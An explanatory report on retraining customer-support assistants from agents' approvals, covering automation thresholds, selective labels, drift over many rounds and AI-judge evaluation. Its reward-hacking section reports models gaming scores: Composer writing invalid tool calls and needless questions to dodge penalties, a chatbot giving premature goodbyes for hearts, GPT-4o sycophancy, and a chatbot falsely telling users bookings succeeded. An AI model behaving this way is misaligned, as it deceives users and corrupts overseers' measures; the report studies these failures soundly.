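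If any of these crosses a limit, the system stops automating that type of issue and sends its proposals back to agents, whose decisions supply new training data. Engineers then retrain both models, set a new threshold and repeat the trial period before restoring automation. Pausing only the affected type of issue is sensible because a problem with refunds doesn't have to stop the assistant from handling address changes.

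The fallback works only if the error shows up in one of those measures. If a company makes its refund rule more generous and the assistant keeps applying the old one, customers who receive too little will complain, but if the rule becomes stricter, as in the refund ticket, customers who receive too much probably won't. Borovkov and colleagues acknowledge that both models can get worse on rare cases in ways that are hard to see in overall figures.

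### The reviews that automation removes

When the assistant acts without review, no agent accepts or rejects the action, so the company gets no label for it. In the invented example, a threshold of 0.8 means the company stops collecting labels on the 500 highest-scoring proposals. Agents still judge the other 500 and accept 245 of them, or 49 percent. Someone who looked only at the new labels might think the assistant had become much worse, but the acceptance rate is lower only because agents no longer review the easier cases.

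The larger problem is that the critic no longer gets feedback on the cases where it is most confident, which statisticians call a selective-labels problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives the example of bail, where a court can learn whether defendants reoffend only if a judge releases them. Retraining on recent records, as T-Tech does, also gradually removes the labels from before automation. T-Tech's quality department scored random chats during live trials, including fully automated ones, but Borovkov and colleagues don't describe using those scores to train the critic.

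As one remedy, *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people review every decision below a confidence threshold and a small random share of those above it. The method then adjusts the threshold according to where reviewers find errors.

Suppose a company wants no more than 10 percent of the assistant's errors to escape review, and it spot-checks 5 percent of high-scoring decisions. Each error found in a spot check represents about 20 errors, 19 of which nobody reviewed. The method therefore raises the threshold by 17 units for each error found in a spot check and lowers it by 0.1 for each error found below the threshold. These changes cancel out when reviewers find 170 errors below the threshold for every one they find in a spot check. Adding the 20 errors that the spot-checked one represents gives 190 in total, of which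 19, or 10 percent, escape review.

Gibbs and colleagues prove that once enough errors have occurred, the expected share that escape stays close to the target, however the errors arise. But they assume that reviewers correct every error in the decisions they check. If agents don't notice out-of-date refunds, those errors never change the threshold. The experiments covered screening harmful requests and labelling data, not customer support.

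Spot checks also have to be recent. A company could check 1,000 automated refunds in September, find no errors, and still not know whether the same replies are right after the refund rule changes in October. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) proves, for fraud detection, that past checks can't guarantee the current error rate unless the company assumes some limit on how quickly that rate can change.

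Checking automated decisions also uses up some of the time that automation saves. Deng simulated random checks on three sets of financial transactions, assuming constant error rates. On one set, the system automated 84.4 percent of decisions, but the human workload was still 24.1 percent of the original because people also had to check some automated decisions. On a set of blockchain transactions, the system automated 81.3 percent of decisions and the human workload was 43.1 percent of the original. More than half of that remaining work was checking automated decisions.

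## What happens over many rounds of retraining

A company that retrains every few weeks soon trains its assistant on replies that earlier versions drafted. Small differences in what agents approve can then add up.

### Errors that shrink and errors that grow

Suppose the assistant gives one of two answers to a certain kind of ticket, one right and one wrong. Agents approve right answers with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The company trains the next version only on the approved drafts, and the new version gives each answer exactly as often as it appears among them.

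The odds of a wrong answer are the share of wrong answers divided by the share of right ones. Approval multiplies the first share by b and the second by a, so every round changes the odds by the same factor:

new odds = old odds × b / a

If agents approve correct answers at a rate a of 0.80 and wrong answers at a rate b of 0.40, the odds of a wrong answer halve each round. But agents may approve a wrong answer more often than a correct one because it reads better, as with the warm $600 draft. If b is 0.85, the odds of a wrong answer grow by about 6 percent each round.

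| Round | Error share if b = 0.40 | Error share if b = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 8.8% |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 15.0% |
| 50 | Under 0.01% | 52.2% |

The adoption rate in the last column rises slightly, from 80.3 percent at the start to 80.8 percent after 20 rounds, while the assistant gets worse. Zhao and colleagues list weekly updates for Airbnb's method, so 20 rounds would take less than five months, compared with five years under the old schedule of updates every three months.

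Real assistants make both kinds of error. Suppose 9 percent of drafts contain errors that agents approve 40 percent of the time, and 1 percent contain attractive errors, which agents approve 85 percent of the time. The share of drafts with errors falls from 10 percent to 1.7 percent after six rounds, then starts rising and reaches 3.6 percent after 20. A company that judged the loop by its first six rounds would see only improvement, although attractive errors would by then make up about nine-tenths of the remaining errors.

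This model leaves out much that can change the result. Training doesn't copy approved replies exactly, and what an assistant learns from one kind of ticket affects its answers to others. Agents' catch rates change as they learn about mistakes or get tired. The model also omits older training data, new policies and whatever agents write when they reject a draft.

### What repeated selection favours

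Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a more general version of this result. In their setup, a model produces several candidates, a person picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Each reply x has a reward r(x), which measures how much people like it, and the chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r(x). With a large number of candidates, the update is:

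p_next(x) = p(x) × e^r(x) / (average of e^r)

Here p(x) is how often the current model gives reply x, and the average covers all of that model's replies. If e^r(x) is the probability that agents approve x, this rule is the same as the one in the two-answer model.

Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r, where r measures how much people like a reply, rises every round toward the highest available value. It rises faster when people like some of the model's replies much more than others. The "human preferences" in the paper's title are whatever leads people to pick a reply, so retraining favours correct replies only if people pick them.

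Selection changes the replies' shares less when there are fewer candidates. With two, as on Airbnb's screen, a reply's share can at most double in a round. If people preferred the wrong answer by the same 0.85 to 0.80, its share would rise from 5 to 5.1 percent in the first round, rather than to 5.3 percent.

Even if each round of retraining changes the model only a little, many rounds can add up to a large change. With many candidates, t rounds have the same effect as training the model once to earn high rewards with β set to 1/t. As in DPO, β sets how strongly training restrains the model from changing. After 20 rounds, this restraint is one-twentieth as strong as after one.

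The proof assumes that people's preferences stay fixed, that rewards have an upper limit, and that training reproduces the selected replies perfectly. The loop also selects only among replies the first model can produce. If no draft ever offers $300, approvals alone can't teach the model to offer it.

Eventually, only the most preferred replies remain. This loss of diversity is harmless when there is one right amount to refund, but the assistant could lose useful ways of handling unusual cases. Ferbach and colleagues showed this effect with an image generator trained on ten categories of pictures. In each round, it produced 50,000 images and a simulated curator kept 2,500. When the curator favoured airplanes, the output collapsed to airplanes within ten rounds.

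The categories also became uneven when the curator favoured images that a classifier could identify confidently, whatever the images showed. This result is more relevant to support work. Agents who choose warm drafts may not intend to promise full refunds, but if warm drafts contain that promise more often, the next model's replies will too.

When original images made up two-thirds of the training data, the categories stayed roughly balanced and the reward rose before levelling off. The two-answer model behaves similarly. If half of every training set is a fixed archive with a 5 percent error share, the attractive error levels off at 5.3 percent. However, the archive limits improvement as well as drift, so the error that agents usually catch levels off at 3.4 percent instead of falling towards zero.

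### When agents disagree

Agents differ in how careful they are and which rules they know. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) studies a retraining loop in which some people select outputs by different standards from everyone else. Its example is a company that pays people to choose bad outputs on a rival's platform, but the mathematics also applies to agents who are misinformed.

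Wei and Zhang prove that the model still improves by the majority's standards if the two groups tend to like the same outputs. If the groups' preferences conflict, improvement is no longer guaranteed. They conclude that adding real data isn't a sufficient defence, but they don't prove that the model gets worse when preferences conflict.

In the two-answer model, errors can become rarer even when many agents are careless. If half the agents approve everything and the other half approve 80 percent of right answers and 40 percent of wrong ones, the odds of an error still fall by 22 percent a round. If the careless agents instead slightly preferred the wrong answer, approving it 85 percent of the time and the right one 80 percent, they would have to outnumber the careful agents by more than eight to one before errors grew. A majority that large could easily arise if all the agents had read the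 same out-of-date help article.

Disagreement can also preserve variety. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) analyses a loop in which each selection follows one of two preferences, chosen at random. The model keeps producing both kinds of favoured output, in roughly the proportions in which people apply the two preferences, if three conditions hold: the preferences favour clearly different outputs, the first model already produces both kinds, and all other outputs keep becoming rarer.

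In image experiments, five equally weighted preferences preserved much more variety than two. But when one of two preferences determined 30 percent of selections, variety was almost as low as with a single preference, whereas in the idealized theory the minority preference would have kept about a 30 percent share.

It is good for replies to vary in tone, but they should agree on the size of a refund. If 30 percent of agents firmly believed in the old rule and always found a $600 draft to choose, the same theory predicts that about 30 percent of drafts would still promise $600. These agents would have more influence than the mildly misled agents above because they would keep adding $600 replies to the training data, however rare those drafts became.

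### When preferences follow the drafts

Agents who read the assistant's drafts all day may come to see its habits as normal. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add this possibility to the theory. They describe preferences and outputs as lists of numbers for features such as tone or topic. After each round, preferences move towards the new model's average output:

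new preference = (1 − s) × old preference + s × average output

People adapt to the model's outputs at speed s. Without outside data, the retraining loop can end with the model producing only one output and people preferring it. Any output can be the one that remains, and one with a large enough initial advantage will be. Adding enough reference data from outside the loop leaves only one stable outcome, which the system reaches from any starting point.

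Wei and colleagues tested this with simulated preferences and an image generator. When the preferences initially favoured airplanes, more than 95 percent of the images were airplanes by round 20. Cats came to dominate when the preferences initially favoured them. With 90 percent reference data, both versions stayed close to an even mix of categories.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of changing preferences, which moved only 1 percent of the way towards the average output each round, or at most 18 percent over 20 rounds. Ferbach and colleagues' theory already predicts this kind of takeover when preferences are fixed, and Wei and colleagues found similar takeovers at other adaptation speeds.

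A company also can't use the theory to decide how much reference data it needs. Even when people have almost no preference between outputs, the proof requires more than five-sixths of the data to come from outside the loop. At the preference strength in the experiment, the proof would allow fewer than one selected example in ten billion, yet the system was stable when one example in ten was selected.

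Choosing the reference data carefully may matter more than having a lot of it. In another test, Wei and colleagues wanted each of four categories to keep at least 8 percent of the output. A reference set designed to meet that goal succeeded when it made up about a third of the data, while an evenly balanced set failed even at half. A support team might similarly do better by filling its reference set with rare issues than by making it larger.

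### Do agents start to write like the assistant?

The obvious source of outside data for a support team is its own agents' writing. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) provides evidence on how that writing changes. It covers 5,172 support agents for a large business software company, which introduced an assistant built on GPT-3 mainly in late 2020 and early 2021.

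To compare chats, the researchers converted the agents' text into lists of numbers and measured their similarity, where 1 means the same content. Before agents had the assistant, the similarity of an agent's text from one month to the next was stable at 0.67. Once they had it, their text became less like their own earlier writing, especially among less skilled agents. The similarity between high- and low-skilled agents' text rose from 0.55 to 0.61, but did not change among agents without the assistant.

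This fits with agents moving towards the assistant's style, since its developer had given top agents' chats extra weight in training. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues call the evidence suggestive, because changes in customers' questions can also change what agents write. They also didn't measure how closely the text matched the assistant's suggestions. On average, agents copied 38 percent of suggestions or typed something very similar, so some of the convergence may be the assistant's own words.

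Software outages are a better test because agents have to work without the assistant. During outages, agents who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than before they had it. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed its suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. The agents who improved seem to have learned from the drafts, although the outage data cover their speed and not their wording.

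If agents learn from the drafts, the replies they send are no longer independent human data. Suppose agents send the $600 draft 300 times. The company then has 300 replies from people promising a full refund, but they all derive from one model and one stale article, so they are weaker evidence for the old rule than 300 independent replies would be. An agent who has often sent that draft may repeat its mistake even when writing a reply from scratch.

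Agents' standards for approving drafts might change too. At the software company, agents who initially followed less than 20 percent of suggestions increased that rate by more than half within five months. They may have learned that the suggestions were good or become less critical, and the adoption figures are consistent with both. The most skilled agents also followed more suggestions over time, although the assistant slightly lowered their resolution rates and customer satisfaction. Brynjolfsson and colleagues worry that these agents will contribute fewer original solutions to future training data.

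### How corrections change the outcome

It would be too pessimistic to conclude that attractive errors must keep growing. The two-answer model discards rejected drafts, but a company can also train on what agents send instead. Suppose every ticket contributes its final reply, and agents get a share m of their replacement replies wrong. If e is the current share of wrong drafts, then:

new error share = b × e + m × [(1 − b) × e + (1 − a) × (1 − e)]

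The first term covers wrong drafts that agents approve, and the second covers wrong replies that they write after rejecting a draft. In the earlier difficult case, where a is 0.80 and b is 0.85, the error share rose from 5 percent to 15 percent in 20 rounds. If agents' replacements are always right, it falls to 0.2 percent instead. Agents approve the same share of right and wrong drafts as before, but the company now keeps their corrections.

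When agents make some mistakes of their own, the error share settles at a level that doesn't depend on where it started:

long-run odds = m / (1 − m) × (1 − a) / (1 − b)

With a and b unchanged, the error share settles at 1.3 percent if agents get 1 percent of their replacements wrong, at 6.6 percent if they get 5 percent wrong, and at 25 percent if they get 20 percent wrong. Corrections can therefore keep the loop stable, but only if agents don't adopt the assistant's errors.

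Fresh tickets alone help less, because the same assistant drafts the replies and the same agents approve them. They help when they bring new information, such as a customer's complaint about a wrong refund. Removing the old help article can work much faster, and telling agents about the new rule also lowers b. In the two-answer model, if b fell from 0.85 to 0.40 after 20 rounds of drift, the error share would drop from 15 percent to 4.2 percent in two rounds.

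T-Tech builds corrections into its retraining loop. Borovkov and colleagues compare this to DAgger, a training method in which an expert supplies the right action in situations the model itself has reached. This prevents a problem with training only on old human logs, where one mistake can put the model in a situation the logs don't cover, leading to more mistakes. But T-Tech's rolling window eventually drops the records from before the assistant was introduced.

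The main results from Airbnb and T-Tech don't show how error rates change over many rounds. Zhao and colleagues compare versions before and after a single pilot. Borovkov and colleagues describe continual retraining, but their live tests compare ways of working, such as automation and human-only support, rather than successive versions of the model.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer some indirect evidence about later versions. Agents who joined later, and so started with a more recent model, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covers agents' productivity over a fairly short period. An attractive error that grew from 5 to 6.7 percent of drafts in five rounds could easily go unnoticed in a measure of issues resolved per hour.

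## How a model can win approval without being right

When support agents approve replies that are appealing but wrong, training reinforces those errors. Training can also reinforce habits that don't answer the customer, such as asking needless questions, if those habits score well. Engineers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured score in a way its designers didn't want. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes how this happens in preference training, where a model learns to produce whatever human judges or scoring models rate highly instead of doing the task.

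The model doesn't need to intend any of this. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, whatever the reason for the high score.

### Better-liked replies with worse citations

Airbnb's pilot may contain a mild example. Zhao and colleagues trained the reply-writing model on pairs of drafts in which agents had marked one as "better" or "significantly better". They also tried keeping only the pairs where the agent had decided to use the preferred draft.

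| Training data | Helpfulness | Citation correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.694 | 0.123 |
| Clear preferences | 0.766 | 0.109 |
| Clear preferences, adopted drafts only | 0.718 | 0.137 |

When the model was trained on preferences alone, helpfulness rose by 10 percent and citation correctness fell by 11 percent. The helpfulness score predicts what agents would prefer, so training on their preferences should raise it almost automatically. Citation correctness is the number of documents that both the model and a human cite, divided by the number that either cites. If the model cites documents A and B and the human cites A, C and D, the score is 1/4, or 0.25.

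An agent can prefer a draft for its tone regardless of which documents it cites, but has more reason to check those documents before using the draft. This is probably why the adoption filter raised citation correctness to 11 percent above the baseline. The filter also eliminated two-thirds of the gain in helpfulness.

A less flattering explanation is that an agent who uses a draft has probably relied on the same documents as the draft, so these examples teach the model to cite what agents cite. If the agent on the refund ticket sends the $600 draft and, like the draft, cites only the old help article, the draft gets a perfect citation score.

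The figures look like reward hacking but don't establish it. Neither measure tests whether the article is current or the refund is right. Zhao and colleagues don't report response correctness for this comparison or say whether chance could explain the differences.

### What different scores taught T-Tech's assistant

T-Tech's newer assistant, which answers customers directly, provides clearer evidence. Stoianov and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies to the same message, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write the higher-scoring ones. The scores came mainly from AI judges, not support agents' approvals, but the team tried several scoring methods, and the results show how a model can exploit whatever a score leaves out.

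| What the score rewarded | Replies flagged for errors | Customer's need addressed | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims backed by evidence | 24.8% | 61.8% | Replies seemed more evasive |
| Verified facts from a human agent's reply | 76.7% | 86.8% | The model added unsupported claims |
| A balance of the two | 32.5% | 68.3% | The model nearly stopped searching the knowledge base |

A separate AI judge flagged replies that made unsupported claims, distorted the evidence or broke a rule. The second version addressed customers' needs most often, but the judge flagged three-quarters of its replies. The model's score included no penalty for adding invented facts to true ones.

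The team added a bonus for finding the right documents so that the third version would start searching again. This cut the share of flagged replies to 26.7 percent, but doubling the bonus raised it to 30.7 percent. Stoianov and colleagues suggest that a larger bonus could let the model reach the maximum score with a weaker answer.

The researchers also tried rewarding the style of human support agents. They built answer templates for common situations and gave higher scores to replies that matched the templates' steps, tone and level of detail. The score still covered evidence, rules and the customer's need. An AI judge then compared this version's replies with those of the final version, which penalized unsupported claims more heavily. Excluding ties, the judge preferred the style-trained version 74.2 percent of the time. The judge agreed reasonably well with people who had compared 1,500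 pairs of answers.

With real customers, the style-trained version did worse than the final version, so a company that chose the one whose replies looked more like a good support agent's would have picked the worse version. Experts found critical errors in 2.8 percent of its conversations, compared with 0.9 percent for the final version. It finished 78.6 percent of conversations without a human, compared with 84.4 percent, and saved less than half as much of human agents' time. The two versions differed in more than the style reward, so style may not explain the whole gap.

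### How Cursor's model avoided bad scores

Cursor makes a programming tool whose model, Composer, writes and edits code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes a training loop much faster than any published for customer support. Cursor releases a version of the model, turns users' reactions into scores, updates the model, and runs tests to check that it hasn't become significantly worse. Cursor can release the new version about five hours after the cycle began.

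The loop seems to work. In a comparison with real users, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28 percent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent. But Composer also learned two ways to avoid bad scores.

The first involved tools. Composer opens a file or runs a command by writing an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid instructions. Composer began writing invalid instructions on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received a negative score for those tasks. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

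Suppose an attempt at a hard task has a 30 percent chance of scoring +1 and a 70 percent chance of scoring −1, for an average of −0.4. Cursor throws away broken instructions without scoring them, so a model that produces one avoids that expected penalty. Training makes failed genuine attempts less likely but does not discourage broken instructions, so broken instructions can take up a growing share of the model's attempts.

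The second trick Composer learned was to put off risky edits by asking the user for more detail. Part of its score came from the edits it made, and a clarifying question contains no edit to penalize. Jackson and colleagues say editing rates would have fallen steeply if nobody had intervened. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the scoring formula, though Jackson and colleagues don't give the new one. Penalizing every question would have been a poor fix, because some requests are ambiguous.

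### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scoring model to predict which replies would get one. They then trained the chatbot to earn high scores for predicted hearts, helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts per version.

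| Weight on hearts | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell in both versions trained on hearts, by similar amounts. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart to begin with, so the 28 percent gain amounts to roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages.

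People often give a heart as they end a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training on these hearts led the chatbot to say goodbye before the conversation was over. When one user typed gibberish several times, the most heavily trained version replied each time with a warm farewell. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

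A score can predict approval very well among ordinary replies and become a worse guide to quality once a model trains on it. Meta had good reason to trust its scoring model, whose predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in Love reactions across ten earlier chatbot versions. But Meta hadn't trained any of those versions to earn Love reactions.

In Meta's training, a model could partly make up for a lower helpfulness score with more predicted hearts. Han and colleagues suggest instead rewarding predicted hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. A support team could similarly count a preference only if the reply passes a fact check.

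### Approval in training and approval at release

Sycophancy is a kind of reward hacking in which a model tells people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update after which GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

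The update had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main score, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, so blaming only the ratings would be too simple.

Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy. It released the model because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

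User approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release. If people overrate agreeable answers, they will reward them in training and again in the trial. A support company would have the same problem if it trained on adoption and released whichever version had the highest adoption rate.

### Do wrong answers become more persuasive?

More worryingly, training on approval may make the remaining errors harder to spot. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with programming problems and questions about long stories. The researchers trained models on signals meant to resemble human judgement, then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely changed. People also accepted wrong answers more often than before the training.

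However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found that it cut the stories off early. In about 86 to 88 percent of examples, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The scoring model was never given the story, so it couldn't reward correct answers, though it could still reward plausible arguments.

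When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training and the reward hacking disappeared. They repeated only one of the three experiments and didn't rerun the part with human judges. They still think the general risk is real, and note that it has already appeared in products trained on users' feedback, but they question how often it arises in ordinary training on feedback from paid annotators. Support agents fall between users and paid annotators, since they know the rules as annotators should, but approve replies while trying to get through their own work.

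The criticism is also relevant to support teams, whose assistants can lack crucial information. If neither the model nor the person judging its draft can see the check-in date, a draft can only win approval by sounding right. This doesn't always lead to reward hacking, though. When Chandna and colleagues put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, but they still didn't see the pattern from the original experiment.

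### Shortcuts to look for in customer support

No published study appears to show that training on support agents' approvals teaches a drafting assistant these tricks. The examples below are hypotheses, each given with the closest evidence for it.

| Possible shortcut | Why it might win approval | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Needless clarifying questions | A question contains no facts for an agent to find wrong | Cursor documented this in a coding model |
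| Unnecessary transfers | The agent gets rid of a difficult case | T-Tech's evidence-only score may have encouraged handing over to a human |
| Vague promises, such as "we'll look into your refund" | There is no amount to check | Replies seemed more evasive under the same T-Tech score |
| Generous refunds | The customer is happy and the chat ends | None documented |
| Confident tone | The draft sounds as if someone has checked it | The disputed experiments on persuasion |

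Transfers are probably the easiest case to test. At T-Tech, agents accepted 92 percent of proposed transfers but only 51 percent of proposed messages. If a model switched a tenth of all its proposals from messages to transfers, and agents kept accepting each type at the same rate, its overall acceptance rate would rise by about four percentage points even if its replies were no better.

Discarded data could create another loophole, as it did at Cursor. A support company might drop tickets on which the search failed or the assistant produced no usable draft, since there is nothing for an agent to approve. If the company then trained the assistant with reinforcement learning, the training would penalize a bad draft more than a failure to produce one.

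The training method affects how likely a model is to win approval without being right. A model that imitates sent replies mostly picks up shortcuts already found in those replies, which limits the risk at Airbnb, where training is mostly imitation. Reinforcement learning lets a model try behaviour that few agents would have written and repeat whatever scores well. Companies that move from imitation to reinforcement learning can therefore expect new kinds of mistakes as well as better replies.

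### Do real users expose the tricks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real users gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users are trying to finish their work and will object, so each attempted trick becomes a kind of bug report. Federico Cassano, research lead on Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that models can sometimes recognize a simulated environment and then try tricks to earn a better score there.

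Watching what happens in real use makes sense because programmers usually find out when code doesn't work, and Cursor can measure whether they keep an edit. But Cursor's own examples don't show that users catch the model's tricks. Cursor discovered the excessive questions, for instance, by monitoring how often the model edited code.

Engineers can also catch odd behaviour in simulations if they look beyond the score. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that during simulated training, engineers noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using the command line and ignoring its other tools. They added rewards to correct such habits. A later version, Composer 2.5, recovered deleted code from leftover files instead of rewriting it. *Cursor's Composer 2.5 Brings Smarter, More Reliable AI Coding Agents* reports that Cursor's monitoring tools helped identify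 this too.

The argument is weaker for customer support because the person who approves a reply often doesn't bear the consequences. A programmer who accepts a bad edit has to deal with the broken code, but an agent who approves a $600 refund that is $300 too high doesn't pay the difference, and the guest who receives it has no reason to complain. The company loses the money, while its approval records and satisfaction ratings both look fine.

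Sometimes the person giving feedback can't see the consequences either. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes a simulation in which a chatbot tried to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. After training on their feedback, the chatbot told them the booking had succeeded. A support agent would be in the same position if an assistant drafted "I've issued your refund" and the agent couldn't see whether the payment had gone through.

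Even when customers see the result, their ratings may not reflect it. T-Tech's newer assistant made far fewer errors than the scripted bot it replaced, but average customer satisfaction fell from 4.45 to 4.38. That drop is small enough to be due to chance, and customers rated only about one conversation in ten. Their behaviour was more informative. Stoianov and colleagues found that the share of customers who returned within 48 hours fell from 34.1 to 28.9 percent.

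Collecting feedback after the outcome is known can help. *RLHS* (2025) tested this in a simulated marketplace where an AI advised shoppers. Training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but sharply reduced the real benefit to shoppers, partly because the AI made false claims, such as saying a product had 8K resolution. The real benefit improved throughout training when the feedback took later outcomes into account.

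A support company could likewise wait to see whether a promised refund arrives before treating the reply as a good example. This would catch a false promise, but not an overgenerous one. The guest who received $600 would be just as satisfied a week later, so to catch the overpayment, somebody would have to compare it with the policy that applied to her booking.

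## Testing a new version before and after release

Engineers can test a new version of the assistant in several ways, including comparing its replies with the policy in force. They can run some tests on stored tickets before release, but other tests need real customers.

| Test | What it can detect | What it could miss on the refund ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Later tickets held back from training | A version that only does well on tickets like its training data | A wrong amount that the people who labelled the tickets also missed |
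| Sealed test set | Apparent gains that come from repeated tuning on the same tickets | A rule that changed after the team wrote the answers |
| AI judges | Common faults that written instructions can describe | An old rule, if the judge relies on the old article |
| Blind human review | Faults that trained reviewers recognize | A rule that the reviewers don't know has changed |
| Limited release | Breakdowns and sudden rises in transfers | An overpaid guest, who doesn't complain |
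| Randomized live comparison | Changes in handling time, satisfaction and repeat contacts | The same overpaid guest |
| Monitoring by issue type | A fault that affects only one kind of ticket | Any error that doesn't affect the chosen measures |

### Later tickets and sealed answers

It makes sense to test a new version on the latest tickets, held back from training, because the assistant will have to answer future ones. At Airbnb, Zhao and colleagues trained on 90 percent of their data and tested on the last 10 percent. But in the pilot, 40 agents each handled 11 cases a day, so the last tenth of 5,000 cases covers little more than one day's work. The test could show whether the model coped with the next day's tickets, but not whether it would cope with policies in force a month later.

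Held-out tickets also become less useful if engineers repeatedly use them to choose between versions. Suppose ten versions each answer 88 percent of tickets correctly and make unrelated mistakes. On 500 test tickets, the highest scorer will typically get about 90 percent by chance, and the company will mistake the two-point difference for an improvement. For comparison, correctness in Airbnb's pilot rose by 3.1 points.

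A sealed test set avoids this problem because engineers use it only on the version they intend to release. Somebody still has to keep its answers up to date. A set that the rental company sealed in September would mark the $300 reply to the refund ticket as wrong.

### How independent was Airbnb's evaluation?

Airbnb's helpfulness score, which predicts what experts such as support agents would prefer, combines two AI judges. One is a small Mistral model that Airbnb trained on human preferences, and the other is GPT-4, which answers seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Each matched the experts' labels about 80 percent of the time.

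Agents also reviewed the replies for correctness, and the test tickets came from the same annotation system as the training data. If most agents believed the old refund rule still applied, they would prefer the $600 draft, the trained judge would learn to score it highly, and the reviewers would mark it as correct, so all these scores could rise while the assistant got worse.

The correctness review is still the most useful of these measures because it covers facts and policy. But Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of test tickets or a margin of error. If there were about 500 tickets and the two versions' mistakes were unrelated, chance could shift the 3.1-point gain by about four points either way. The margin would be narrower if both versions tended to fail on the same tickets.

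The human comparison is stronger evidence of a real change. People preferred the new version's replies 60.12 percent of the time and the baseline's 33.32 percent, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance even with only 100 comparisons.

The comparison doesn't show that the preferred replies were correct, since a preference only ranks two drafts. It also doesn't measure customers' reactions. Because it leaves out the version trained on offline annotations, it can't show how much of the preference came from annotating during live work.

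### How well AI judges match people

Gupta and colleagues compared Nubank's AI judges with human reviewers and disclosed more about the test than most companies do. Three analysts passed or failed each conversation and explained why, and the majority decided the label. An optimization program then used the explanations to rewrite the judges' instructions. The team measured the judges' accuracy on the 30 percent of conversations it had held back.

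| What the judge checked | Always choosing the commoner label | First instructions | Rewritten instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in reissuing a card | 51.11% | 77.78% | 82.00% |
| Collecting the delivery address | 77.78% | 68.88% | 88.89% |
| Checking card-delivery data | 56.62% | 58.07% | 73.01% |
| Conciseness | 51.11% | 74.00% | 76.89% |

Rewriting clearly helped, but the judge of delivery data still disagreed with the analysts on more than a quarter of conversations. The highest score, 88.89 percent, comes from only 27 conversations, held back from the 90 in the address data set. The judge got 24 of them right, while always choosing the more common label would have got 21. The paper gives this result a margin of error of zero, but that margin covers only variation between repeated runs and doesn't account for the small number of conversations.

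The team also measured whether different judges agreed with one another, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges agree on 90 percent of conversations and would agree on 50 percent by chance, kappa is 0.8. For the card-reissue check, kappa between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 was 0.109 with the first instructions. With the rewritten instructions, most pairs of models scored above 0.7, and the pair of GPT-5 and o3 reached 0.950.

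These figures compare AI models with each other, not with the analysts. They show that the new instructions are clear enough for different models to apply the same way. The judge that the team tested against the analysts was still wrong 18 percent of the time on the same check, and because the judges agree so closely, they probably share many of those mistakes.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much shared mistakes matter. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent judges:

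n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten judges, made by giving each of five open models two styles of instructions, had a correlation of 0.206, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from different companies were each much more accurate, at 91 to 93 percent, but their correlation was 0.56, so together they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A company that asks three leading models to check a refund therefore gets much less than three independent opinions.

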